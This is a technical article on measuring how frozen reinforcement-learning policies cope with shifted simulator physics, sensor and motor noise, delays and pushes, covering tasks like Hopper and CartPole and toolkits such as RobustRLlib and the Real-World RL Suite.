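# Measuring how reinforcement-learning agents generalise by shifting environment parameters and injecting noise

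## What is being measured: policies, environment parameters and noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. This takes millions of steps, so most of it happens in simulators. A simulated robot has exactly the mass, friction and motor strength set in a file, and usually no sensor noise, whereas a real robot wears down, carries loads and has errors in its joint-angle readings. To test whether what an agent has learned holds under other conditions, researchers change the simulator after training. They make the robot's body heavier or the floor more slippery, or add noise to its sensor readings, and record how much reward the agent still collects.

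### Rewards, returns and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a transition function P(s′ | s, a). The transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. At every time step the agent observes the state, acts and receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. Training algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, often 0.99 per step, but researchers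 normally report test returns as undiscounted sums.

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* makes a good example. It is a one-legged figure confined to a vertical plane, one of the test environments in the foundation's Gymnasium library. The state reaches the agent as 11 numbers (a height, angles and velocities), and the action is three torques, for the thigh, leg and foot joints. The reward at each step is

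1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torque commands).

An episode runs for up to 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, or eight simulated seconds, but stops early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Different behaviour can produce similar returns. A hopper that stands still for the full eight seconds gets a return of about 1,000, and so does one that travels at 2.8 metres a second and falls after about two seconds.

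Four other tasks recur in this literature. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and earns one point per step until the pole tips past 12 degrees, the cart moves too far from the centre or 500 steps have passed. *Pendulum* starts a rod at a random angle, and the agent must swing it upright and hold it there with limited torque. Every reward is zero or negative, so a good return is close to zero. *Walker2D* adds a second leg to Hopper and is controlled by six torques. *Half Cheetah* is a two-dimensional runner with one front and one back leg, also controlled by six torques. Its episodes never end early, so an agent that falls loses speed but can keep moving for the remaining steps.

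Environment names and version numbers can mislead. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019), an early benchmark of robustness to altered physics, uses "Pendulum" for what the library calls *Inverted Pendulum*. That task is cart-pole run in *MuJoCo*, the physics engine also used for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The nominal Walker2d has also changed between versions. Versions 2 to 4 gave the left foot a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, and version 5 gives both feet 1.9. A policy trained on version 2 and tested on version 5 therefore undergoes a parameter shift even if the experimenter didn't intend one.

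Four learning algorithms come up repeatedly. They all represent the policy with a neural network but differ in how they adjust it.

- Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far the policy may move in one update.
- Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) works in much the same way with a cheaper limit: it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, 20 per cent in Zhao and colleagues' settings.
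- Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) trains a second network to estimate the return that an action will lead to, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.
- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) also learns such estimates, but adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random.

After training, the tester freezes the policy's network weights. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this protocol to 20 algorithms. Each starts from the same nominal task, trains by its own procedure, and is then tested on the same grid of 220 perturbations.

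### Where parameters and noise enter the loop

Zhao and colleagues split the environment into three functions, and a disturbance can enter through any of them. The function f turns the true state into an observation, g turns a command into a force, and h turns the state and force into the next state. Each function has parameters θ and a noise term of size σ.

| Function | Equation | Example of a change in θ | Example of noise σ |
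|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | oₜ ~ N( f(sₜ; θᶠ), σᵒ ) | a different camera | a noisy joint sensor |
| Actuation | uₜ ~ N( g(aₜ; θᵍ), σᵘ ) | a worn motor | jitter inside the motor |
| Transition | sₜ₊₁ ~ N( h(sₜ, uₜ; θʰ), σˢ ) | a heavier body | gusting wind |

Here sₜ is the true state at step t, oₜ is what the policy receives, aₜ is the command it issues, and uₜ is the force or torque the motors deliver. N(m, σ) is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with centre m and spread σ, and ~ means that the left side is a random draw from the right. Zhao and colleagues choose normal distributions for simplicity, but any other distribution would work. A fourth equation, s₀ ~ N(μ + θ⁰, σ⁰), gives the starting state, which is drawn once per episode.

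Suppose a Hopper with a worn motor, a cheap tilt sensor and a load on its back is moving in wind. Its torso leans by 0.10 radians, but the sensor adds a random error and reports 0.12. The policy receives only this reading and commands a torque of 0.5. The motor delivers 80 per cent of any command, in this case 0.4, and random jitter raises that to 0.41. The physics engine then computes the next state for a body 20 per cent heavier than the one in training, with a small push from a gust. The sensor error, jitter and gust take new random values at each step, while the motor's strength and the body's weight stay fixed until the episode ends.

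A full set of θ and σ values defines a domain, and any difference in these values between training and testing is a domain shift. If a policy trains without noise and is tested with it, the change from σ = 0 to σ > 0 is a domain shift, even if every mass and friction coefficient stays the same.

Whether a disturbance belongs in θʰ or σˢ depends more on how long it lasts than on what it acts on. A steady headwind belongs in θʰ, and wind that changes at every step belongs in σˢ. Zhao and colleagues build their tests on this contrast. They redraw physical parameters such as the wind at each step for what they call environment noise, and draw them once at the start of the episode for domain shift. Walker2d runs at 125 steps a second, so errors that change sign at random partly cancel before the body has moved far, while a constant error pushes the same way throughout. Many real disturbances fall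 between the two. A gust that lasts half a second spans about 60 steps, and a model with independent draws at each step cannot represent it.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments also vary fewer parameters than their equations include. They shift only θʰ (masses, friction, gravity, wind) and hold θᶠ and θᵍ at their training values, so their parameter shifts don't include worn motors or replaced cameras. Chen and colleagues also distinguish observation, action and dynamics, but define the categories differently. Their "dynamic shift" combines physical parameters, external pushes and process noise, so a score for robustness to "dynamics" measures a different quantity in each study. They separately label each perturbation as random, fixed or adversarial, and they add shifts in reward, timing and the appearance of the task.

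### Return under domain shift

Write Θ for one complete set of environment settings. The test return of a policy π at Θ is its expected return in that single environment:

η(π; Θ) = E[ R(τ) ],

where τ is an episode and R(τ) its return. In practice this is an average over repeated runs, 20 per condition for Zhao and colleagues. If the settings themselves vary, with probabilities p(Θ), the expected test return averages once more:

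η(π; p) = E[ η(π; Θ) ], with Θ drawn from p.

Generalisation under domain shift is then η(π_train; p_test), where π_train is the policy that maximises expected return under the training distribution p_train, and p_test is a different distribution. In practice, the policy tested is the one that training produced, because no algorithm is guaranteed to find the true maximum. The second average can hide how much a policy's return varies between environments. If light and heavy bodies are equally likely, a policy that gets a return of 3,000 with a light body and 1,000 with a heavy one has the same expected return as a policy that gets 2,000 with either.

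*A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement as a contextual Markov decision process. The context, here parameter values such as the body's mass, changes only between episodes, and the agent usually cannot observe it. The survey defines a generalisation gap as the return in the training contexts minus the return in the test contexts. A small gap does not by itself show that a policy is good, since a policy that falls over immediately in every environment has a gap of about zero.

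Zhao (2020), in *Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning with multiple tasks and domains*, distinguishes robustness to environmental change from transfer between tasks and from overfitting to the training episodes. This overfitting can happen even when the physics stays the same. In the MuJoCo tasks, the environment's only randomness is the starting state, which is set by a random seed, and an agent trained on a few seeds can memorise them. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. In one task, Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. Agents trained on one or two seeds overfitted, while those trained on five or more coped with new box positions.

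The same paper contains one of the early tests with injected noise. Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the observations of finished Thrower policies and got these average returns (closer to zero is better):

| Noise variance | 1 training seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −99.1 | −74.4 | −52.3 | −52.7 | −49.8 |
| 0.1 | −106.0 | −84.8 | −69.0 | −72.6 | −64.2 |
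| 0.2 | −114.8 | −100.0 | −106.3 | −103.0 | −93.7 |

Zhang and colleagues read this as further evidence that more training seeds help, and the 100-seed policy does best in every row. But it loses 44 points when noise is added, compared with 16 for the one-seed policy, and at the highest noise level the five-seed policy falls behind the two-seed one. Learning to handle new starting states seems to have given the policies little protection against bad sensors.

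Their other results show that noise variances can't be compared across tasks without considering units. In cart-pole, noise with a variance of 0.002 cut the return of the 100-seed policy from 122.4 to 35.8. In Reacher, where a two-link arm reaches for a target, a variance five hundred times larger, 1.0, lowered the return only from −11.4 to −14.3. A variance of 0.002 is a standard deviation of about 0.045, which for the pole's angle is a fifth of the 0.21 radians at which the episode ends. Papers also differ in how they report the noise level. Zhang and colleagues give the variance σ², while Zhao and colleagues call σ a variance when they define their model and a scale when they compute scores.

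These tests also do not measure adaptation. Kirk and colleagues use the term zero-shot policy transfer for an evaluation that allows no further training and no data from the test environments. An agent that would master the heavier body after ten minutes of practice gets no credit for it. Even with frozen weights, a network with memory can still respond within an episode to how the body has been moving, but it must have learned to do this in training.

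### Where the method came from

The first tests of this kind rewarded adaptation. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described a format they had developed for a 2008 competition, which consisted of a set of decision problems and a probability distribution over them. In a helicopter-hovering event of this type, each trial had a different, unknown wind, so the agent had to learn during the trial. The format guarded against tuning. The best policy for Mountain Car, a widely used benchmark, was already publicly known, so a "learning algorithm" that played that policy from the first episode would beat every competitor that had to learn, without learning anything itself.

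In their 2011 paper, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson and colleagues renamed the format "generalized environments" and named the problem "evaluation overfitting", which occurs when an algorithm does well in the evaluation but not across the range of conditions the evaluation stands for. They proposed that the evaluator draw fresh test environments from a distribution that the designer either knows (the open version) or can sample only through a fixed set of tuning environments (the secret version).

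Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on variants of three classic tasks. Each variant distorted the observations in its own way and added a random perturbation between −N and N to the transitions at every step. They drew N once per environment from the range 0 to 0.5, so the noise level was itself an environment parameter. They tuned each of three learners over 3,024 configurations on 25 environments and tested the best configurations on 100 new ones. A learner that adjusted itself to the range of sensor values it met clearly beat one with a fixed, very wide range, and roughly matched one that had the true range from the start. This ability would have been no use in a single fixed environment, because the designer could have looked up the range. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test to favour the adaptive learner. They also found that averages can mislead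 when tasks have rewards on different scales. When they pooled the three tasks, the configuration with the best average score lost significantly often to another in head-to-head trials.

Robotics supplied a second motive. Roboticists call the mismatch between a simulator and the physical world the reality gap. Zhao and colleagues argue that better modelling can never fully close this gap, so an agent trained in simulation will always meet some domain shift on a real machine. Researchers approximate that shift by deliberately introducing differences between two simulated environments, though how good the approximation is remains an empirical question.

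In 2018, when researchers mostly scored deep reinforcement-learning agents on the environment they had trained in, several groups studied how well such agents generalise. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that agents with optimal training rewards could perform very differently at test, and that common ways of adding randomness did not reliably prevent or even reveal overfitting. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau contributed the split between training and test seeds and the observation noise, while Packer and colleagues altered physical parameters such as a robot's mass and length. Zhao and colleagues then combined noise and parameter shifts in one benchmark. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues criticised much current research for still evaluating policies on exactly the environment they had trained in.

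## Building the shifted and noisy test tasks

Two experimenters can both report adding 10 per cent noise to Hopper but run quite different tests. The noise may affect the sensors or the motors, and it may change at every step or stay fixed for a whole episode. The "10 per cent" may be a standard deviation, a variance or the width of a range. The experimenter has to record all of these choices to make the test repeatable.

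### Specifying a perturbation

Chen and colleagues define each perturbation in RobustRLlib by seven fields: source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, optional schedule and seed. Filling them in takes a tester through most of the procedure:

1. Freeze the policy, including any running statistics that it uses to rescale its inputs. If the policy chooses actions at random, decide whether it will sample them or always play its average command.
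2. Choose the source, which is the place where the change enters: observations, actions, dynamics or timing.
3. Choose the factor, which is the quantity to change, such as gravity or one sensor channel.
4. Choose the mode and magnitude. A parametric change assigns a stated value and a stochastic one draws it at random. A non-stationary change varies during the episode, and an adversarial one searches for a value that harms this particular policy.
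5. Set the resampling rule: a new draw at every step, one per episode, or none. A schedule, if there is one, gives the times at which the change is active and how its size evolves.
6. Fix the seed of the random-number generator.
7. Run the episodes, in the nominal environment as well as the perturbed one.

It is safer to compare studies by the factor they change than by the source they assign it to. Chen and colleagues classify a weakened motor under dynamics because they produce it by multiplying the simulator's gear setting, which converts a command into a torque, whereas Zhao and colleagues classify it under actuation.

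Several toolkits can also add noise to the reward. This noise can't change how a frozen policy acts, because the policy no longer learns from rewards. Chen and colleagues corrupt rewards only during training.

Seeds matter most when a study compares policies. Chen and colleagues run 20 paired episodes per condition for each of five training seeds. In a paired design, every policy is tested with the same starting states and random draws, so luck accounts for less of the difference between their returns. Each perturbation in RobustRLlib has its own random stream. If they shared one stream, turning on action noise would use up random numbers and so change the sensor noise.

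Extra episodes help only if something varies between them. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested each cart-pole policy on 25 episodes from a single starting state. If the disturbance is a constant force and the policy always takes its mean action, all 25 episodes are identical.

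The table below lists the main operators. A zero subscript marks a nominal value, and a tilde marks an altered one. N(0, σ) is a normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and U(−w, w) is a uniform draw between −w and w. ŝᵢ is the standard deviation of sensor reading i during ordinary running.

| Operator | Formula | New draw |
|---|---|---|
| Scale a parameter | θ = k·θ₀ | none |
| Set a parameter | θ = c | none |
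| Random multiplier | θ = θ₀·eˣ, with x uniform from ln a to ln b | each episode |
| Gaussian sensor noise | õᵢ = oᵢ + N(0, σ) | each step |
| Uniform sensor noise | õᵢ = oᵢ + U(−w, w) | each step |
| Relative sensor noise | õᵢ = oᵢ + N(0, c·ŝᵢ) | each step |
| Sensor bias | õᵢ = oᵢ + bᵢ | each episode |
| Dropped sensor | õᵢ = 0 for k steps | fault starts with probability p per step |
| Stuck sensor | õᵢ = last good reading, for k steps | fault starts with probability p per step |
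| Action noise before clipping | ã = clip(a + N(0, σ)) | each step |
| Action noise after clipping | ã = clip(a) + N(0, σ) | each step |
| State noise | q̃ = q + N(0, σ_q), ṽ = v + N(0, σ_v) | each step |
| Push | force F on one body for d steps in every n | direction, at each push |
| Observation delay | õ(t) = o(t − δ) | none, or each episode |
| Action delay | ãₜ = aₜ₋ₙ | none, or each episode |

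### Physical parameters

Multiplying a parameter changes it unless its nominal value is zero. The nominal Hopper has no wind, for example, so the tester has to set a wind value directly. When the multiplier is random, its distribution can favour values above or below nominal. A uniform draw between 0.5 and 2 gives a value above nominal two times in three. RobustRLlib's log-uniform operator draws the logarithm of the multiplier uniformly, which makes values above and below nominal equally likely over this range.

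The Real-World RL Suite, presented in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), changes physical parameters between episodes, at intervals of one to 100 episodes in the paper's experiments. Its cyclic schedule adds a random positive amount each time until the parameter reaches its upper limit, then returns it to the lower one. This imitates a part that wears out and is then replaced. A learning agent can track this slow drift, but for a frozen policy without memory across episodes, each change is a separate parameter shift.

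The parameters can also change faster, as in Zhao and colleagues' environment noise. Such rapid change is plausible for wind, but a body's mass doesn't physically vary that way. Between these extremes, Chen and colleagues vary Hopper's motor strength smoothly within the episode. One schedule lowers it linearly from 100 to 80 per cent over 1,000 steps, and another cycles it between 80 and 120 per cent every 500 steps, or four seconds.

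Under a schedule, the severity of the test depends on how long the policy survives. On the falling ramp, a hopper that falls over at step 250 has always had at least 95 per cent of its motor strength, while one that survives to the end has coped with 80 per cent. So comparing the two policies' returns understates the difference between them.

A schedule can be ambiguous even when its formula is in print. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, vary gravity for a four-legged robot as

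g = 14.715 + 4.905 · sin(0.5 i).

The wave is centred on one and a half times the Earth's gravity of 9.81 metres per second squared, and its lowest point is the normal value. The test therefore raises average gravity by 50 per cent and adds a fluctuation around that higher average, rather than adding noise around the normal value. It is also unclear what i counts. The variable's name in the code suggests episodes, but Gu and colleagues describe it as the training step number. If i counts episodes, gravity stays constant within each one and the test is a parameter shift. If it counts time steps, gravity completes a full cycle about every 13 steps.

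### Sensor readings

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 is stronger than uniform noise with a half-width of 0.10, because a uniform draw between −0.10 and 0.10 has a standard deviation of only 0.058. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, uses 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 as low, medium and high levels of observation noise. These numbers are standard deviations for Gaussian noise, half-widths for uniform noise and sizes for constant offsets, so "medium" uniform noise is much milder than "medium" Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues' Hopper tests have the same mismatch, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for Gaussian noise and a half-width of 0.10 for uniform noise. Chen and colleagues do match the two when they corrupt training rewards, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and uniform noise with a range of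 ±0.866, which has the same standard deviation.

Gu and colleagues call σ a variance when they define their noise but a standard deviation when they report their experiments. For σ = 0.1, the noise is about three times as large if σ is the variance.

Relative noise scales the error on each sensor to that sensor's usual variation, so it works for sensors with different units. Suppose a robot's torso tilt normally varies by 0.05 radians and a joint's speed by 2 radians a second. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on both produces errors twice the usual variation in tilt but only 5% of the usual variation in speed. Relative noise with c = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.005 for the tilt and 0.2 for the speed. The tester has to measure the usual variation, ŝᵢ, once and use it for every policy. Measuring it separately for each policy would give smaller errors to a policy that moves the robot stiffly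 than to one that moves it freely.

A constant bias represents a badly calibrated sensor, while dropped and stuck sensors represent faults that come and go. In the Real-World RL Suite, each component of the observation fails independently, and the user sets the probability of failure per step and the duration. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues try probabilities up to 0.7 and durations up to 50 steps. Even if a working sensor fails with a probability of only 0.01 at each step, it is out about a third of the time when each failure lasts 50 steps. The suite's walking robot has 18 observation values, so on average six would be missing at any moment.

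When a sensor drops out, its reading becomes zero. A torso tilt of zero means the robot is perfectly upright, but a torso height of zero is impossible because Hopper's episode ends when the height falls below 0.7 metres.

Some observations also include inputs that don't come from sensors. For example, a piano-playing policy receives the keys it should press next. Xu and colleagues add noise to the readings of the hands and keys but not to these targets. Noise on the targets would give the policy the wrong notes to play, which is a different problem from poor sensing.

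### Commands, motion and outside forces

For state noise, Chen and colleagues add errors to Hopper's true positions (σ = 0.001) and velocities (σ = 0.01) after each simulator step. These errors are much smaller than sensor noise of 0.10, but they persist until the policy or the physics corrects them, whereas a sensor error lasts only until the next reading. Uncorrected velocity errors would build up to a standard deviation of about 0.11 within one second, or 125 steps.

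Pushes are short forces on a chosen body. One of Chen and colleagues' Hopper tests applies 60 newtons to the torso for 12 steps in every 250, in a random direction each time. Another, which combines several disturbances, applies 119 newtons for 10 steps in every 625. The second force is twice as large but shorter, so each push transfers only about 1.7 times as much momentum (force multiplied by duration), 9.5 newton-seconds against 5.8.

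Glossop and colleagues compare disturbances by their shape over time. They inject each shape into the observations of a cart-pole, into the force on the cart, or into a tapping force on the tip of the pole:

- White noise draws a new value at every step.
- A step disturbance switches on two steps into the episode and stays on.
- An impulse starts at the same moment and lasts two steps.
- A sawtooth wave climbs steadily, drops back at once and repeats.
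- A triangle wave climbs and falls at the same rate.

The shapes have very different effects, but disturbances of equal height are not equally strong. Over a full episode of 250 steps, a step disturbance of height A has a root-mean-square size of almost exactly A, compared with 0.09 A for an impulse of the same height and 0.58 A for a sawtooth or triangle wave that starts from zero. These sawtooth and triangle waves also average A/2, so they contain a constant bias as well as a fluctuation. To isolate the effect of shape, testers should match the strengths and centre the waves on zero.

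### Delays

To simulate delayed sensing, RobustRLlib keeps a timestamped history of observations and interpolates between neighbouring ones. Hopper's policy acts every 8 milliseconds, so with a 4-millisecond delay it receives the midpoint between the current and previous observations. If the requested time falls before the episode starts, the policy receives the starting observation. For actions, RobustRLlib uses a buffer that delays them by a whole number of steps, and it uses the first action to fill the steps before a delayed action is available.

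The Real-World RL Suite counts all delays in whole steps. A step on Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds, so a tester who wanted to reproduce a 12-millisecond sensor lag would have to round it to 8 or 16. Step length also varies between robots, so their delays can be compared in milliseconds but not in steps. Three steps last 24 milliseconds on Hopper but 60 on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose simulated policy acts 50 times a second.

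Interpolation averages readings, so it can also reduce noise. If the tester adds independent noise to each reading and then delays the result by half a step, the averaging cuts the noise by 29 per cent. Noise added after the delay stays at full strength. Because the order matters, RobustRLlib takes compound shifts as an ordered list.

A slow computer can cause two timing faults, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues model separately. If each decision takes too long to arrive, the robot executes a command based on an old observation, which is an action delay. If the computer can't make decisions often enough, the robot repeats its last command for several steps. RobustRLlib has a related operator that adds a random extra time to each control period, rounds the total to a multiple of the simulator's small time step, and holds the command for that long. For a task in which a robot arm pushes an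 object, its settings add an average of between 2.5 and 20 milliseconds.

### A worked example on Hopper

Suppose a tester wants to know how a Hopper policy copes with a body 20 per cent heavier, moderately noisy sensors and imprecise motors. The specification has three entries:

| Field | Mass | Sensors | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | dynamics | observation | action |
| Factor | every body part | all 11 readings | all 3 torques |
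| Mode | parametric | stochastic | stochastic |
| Magnitude | ×1.2 | 0.1 × ŝᵢ | σ = 0.1, after clipping |
| Resampling | fixed for the episode | each step | each step |
| Schedule | none | none | none |
| Seed | not needed | episode number, sensor stream | episode number, motor stream |

In pseudocode, the test runs as follows:

```
freeze policy weights and input-scaling statistics
s_hat = standard deviation of each reading over nominal episodes

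for k in 0 ... 19:
    model = fresh copy of Hopper
    multiply every body's mass by 1.2
    multiply every body's rotational inertia by 1.2
    recompute constants that depend on mass

    sensor_rng = random_stream(k, "sensor")
    motor_rng  = random_stream(k, "motor")
    state  = reset(model, seed = k)
    total  = 0
    ended  = false

    while not ended:                      # at most 1,000 steps
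        obs     = observe(state)
        obs     = obs + 0.1 * s_hat * sensor_rng.normal(11)
        command = clip(policy.mean_action(obs), -1, 1)
        applied = command + 0.1 * motor_rng.normal(3)
        state, reward, ended = step(model, applied)
        total   = total + reward          # from the true state

    save total
```

Without a fresh copy at the start of each episode, the mass would grow by another 20 per cent every time, and by the twentieth episode the hopper would weigh 38 times its nominal weight. The tester then runs the same 20 seeds with no perturbation, and ideally with each perturbation alone, because they cannot tell from the combined result which of the three caused any drop in performance.

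### Implementation choices that change the result

The effect of action noise depends on whether it is added before or after clipping. Hopper accepts commands between −1 and 1. Suppose a policy outputs 1.8. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 before clipping gives perhaps 1.7 or 1.9, and both are clipped to 1, so the noise has no effect. If the tester adds the noise after clipping, the command can go above or below 1. If the physics engine then enforces the limit again, it removes the upward errors and keeps the downward ones, so symmetric noise slightly reduces the average torque.

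Adding noise before actions are clipped can bias comparisons between algorithms. Zhao and colleagues add noise directly to the policy's output. Their PPO network ends in a linear layer, which can produce any number, while their DDPG network ends in a function that keeps the output between −1 and 1. If the environment then clips the sum, it can remove more of the noise from a PPO policy with large outputs than from any DDPG policy, and the PPO policy may look more robust for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues add noise after clipping when they test it alone on Hopper (σ = 0.10), but before clipping in their compound test (σ = 0.06).

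**Input scaling.** Zhao and colleagues' policies subtract a running mean from each observation and divide by a running measure of its spread. Noise added before this step is also divided by the spread, so a fixed σ has the largest effect on the readings that normally vary least. Noise added afterwards is relative to each reading's normal spread. Placement also matters when a dropped sensor is set to zero, because zero after scaling is the average reading and therefore fairly harmless. If the running statistics keep updating during the test, they will slowly adjust for a constant sensor bias, and the policy is no longer frozen.

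In Gu and colleagues' framework, the environment computes the reward from the true state and the action carried out. Reward noise affects only the copy that the agent sees, and the objective sums the true rewards, whereas Xu and colleagues' objective sums the perturbed ones. Noise that averages zero doesn't change the expected total, but a constant offset does. Xu and colleagues' highest offset, 0.5 per step, would add about 200 points over the 399 steps of *Für Elise* even if the agent played no more correct notes. Observation delay can cause a similar error. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues define the agent's reward under delay by pairing the current action with the old state, so a tester who wants the robot's real performance has to record the undelayed reward separately.

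Using the true state matters even more for the rule that ends an episode. If Hopper's 0.2-radian tilt limit applied to the noisy reading, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 would push the reading past the limit on 4.6 per cent of steps even if the torso were perfectly upright. The average episode would then last about 22 steps, and the return would fall sharply whatever the policy did.

A body's mass determines how hard it is to lift or accelerate, and its rotational inertia determines how hard it is to turn. MuJoCo stores the two separately. Raising only the mass by 20 per cent is like fixing a very compact weight at the body's centre, whereas making the body uniformly denser by 20 per cent raises both. Both tests are valid, but they pose different balancing problems, and "mass ×1.2" could describe either. The Real-World RL Suite can vary the density of its four-legged robot's torso, which changes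 mass and inertia together.

The effect of changing a body's length is even harder to isolate. Gu and colleagues vary Hopper's torso between 0.3 and 0.5 metres. At constant density, a longer torso is also heavier and harder to rotate, and it raises the body relative to the 0.7-metre height at which the episode ends, so a drop in return can't be attributed to length alone.

### What current toolkits support

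Together, four toolkits cover most of these operators. Chen and colleagues compared several, counting only the perturbations that each publication had evaluated. They credited the Real-World RL Suite with delays and compound shifts, and Robust-Gymnasium with perturbations to observations, actions, dynamics and rewards, but not with delays. OmniPiano came out a month later. The table follows the toolkits' published descriptions.

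| | Real-World RL Suite | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib | OmniPiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| Tasks | cart-pole and three walking robots | over 60, including arms, hands and teams of agents | 11 control tasks and 3 advanced robot tasks | piano playing with one to five hands |
| Observations | Gaussian, dropped, stuck | Gaussian, uniform, adversarial | Gaussian, uniform, relative, bias, adversarial | Gaussian, uniform, constant offset |
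| Actions | Gaussian, dropped, stuck, repeated | Gaussian, uniform, adversarial | Gaussian, uniform, constant offset, adversarial | Gaussian, uniform, constant offset |
| Physics | lengths, mass or density, damping, friction | gravity, wind, body shape | gravity, body, motors, friction, wind, pushes, state noise | gravity, fingertip friction, starting hand position |
| Delays | whole steps | none evaluated | interpolated sensing, whole-step actions, variable control period | none listed |
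| Redraw of physics | every episode or less often | step, episode or chosen interval | fixed, each episode, or on a schedule | step or episode |
| Compound shifts | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A benchmark that supports a perturbation may not have been used to test frozen policies with it. In most of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' experiments, the agent trains with the delay or noise already present, so the results show how well it can learn under those conditions. The exception is a sweep of physical parameters, in which they take a policy trained without disturbances and then change the robot. Gu and colleagues report both "in-training" tests, where the disturbance is present throughout, and "post-training" tests, where it appears only after training. Xu and colleagues plot evaluation reward at intervals during training. Chen and colleagues freeze every policy before running their main grid.

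RobustRLlib has the widest choice of operators for frozen-policy tests on Hopper and Walker2d, but its published index lists none for dropped or stuck sensors. The Real-World RL Suite can simulate both faults, but it uses different versions of the walking tasks and has no interpolated delays. A tester who wants a stuck sensor and a 4-millisecond lag in the same Hopper episode therefore has to implement at least one of them.

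## Choosing how far to shift and what to train on

Making a robot's body 20 per cent heavier can be a mild test for one policy and a severe test for another, depending on the masses each trained on. A policy trained only at the nominal mass has no experience with heavier bodies, whereas one trained at 0.7 to 1.3 times that mass has trained on similar bodies many times. A score under a parameter shift is therefore hard to interpret without the training conditions.

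### Inside and outside the training range

Most studies use either fixed training, which keeps the nominal environment in every episode, or domain randomisation, which redraws chosen parameters from a range, usually at the start of each episode. After randomised training, tests inside the range measure interpolation and tests outside it measure extrapolation. After fixed training, the range is a single point, so even a small parameter shift is an extrapolation.

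The same test grid can thus pose different problems for policies trained on different parameter values. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Chen and colleagues train one version of SAC with gravity, morphology (the build of the body) and motor strength varying between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal. Their mildest test level multiplies one of these parameters by 0.9 or 1.1, the edges of that range, and their other three levels lie outside it. Ordinary SAC trains on nominal values, so all four levels lie outside its training conditions.

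Chen and colleagues test each policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid under 31 conditions, defined relative to a training range. Six conditions are inside the range, 18 are on its boundary, five are beyond it and two are unshifted. For example, the randomised policies train with friction between 0.2 and 1.1, and one test beyond the range lowers it to 0.1. Another multiplies the mass of the robot's links by 1.5, whereas the multiplier in training was at most 1.3. These labels don't fit plain PPO, which trains on the nominal robot and so has no training range.

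When several parameters vary, a test can also combine values that the agent has met separately but never together. Suppose half the training episodes vary friction under normal gravity, and the other half vary gravity with normal friction. Low friction with low gravity is then a new combination, but a tester who checked each parameter only against its own training range would wrongly class it as interpolation. Drawing every parameter independently in training avoids this problem, given enough episodes.

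### A benchmark with three ranges

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the choice of training and test range into a benchmark. They modified six environments: CartPole, Pendulum, versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper from a simulator library called Roboschool, MountainCar (a car must climb a hill) and Acrobot (a two-link pendulum must swing its tip up to a target height). Each environment has three versions:

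- Deterministic (D) keeps every parameter at its default value.
- Random (R) draws each parameter uniformly from an interval around the default at the start of every episode.
- Extreme (E) draws each parameter from two further intervals, one just below R's and one just above it.

For CartPole the ranges are as follows.

| Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push force | 10 | 5 to 15 | 1 to 5, or 15 to 20 |
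| Pole length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.25, or 0.75 to 1.0 |
| Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.5 to 1.0 |

In E, all three parameters are extreme at once. If the three parameters are the axes of a box, R is a smaller box inside it and E consists of the eight corner regions. R and E each fill about an eighth of the box. Neither covers the remaining three quarters, where one or two parameters are extreme and the others moderate, so the benchmark never includes a cart-pole with an unusually long pole but an ordinary mass and push force.

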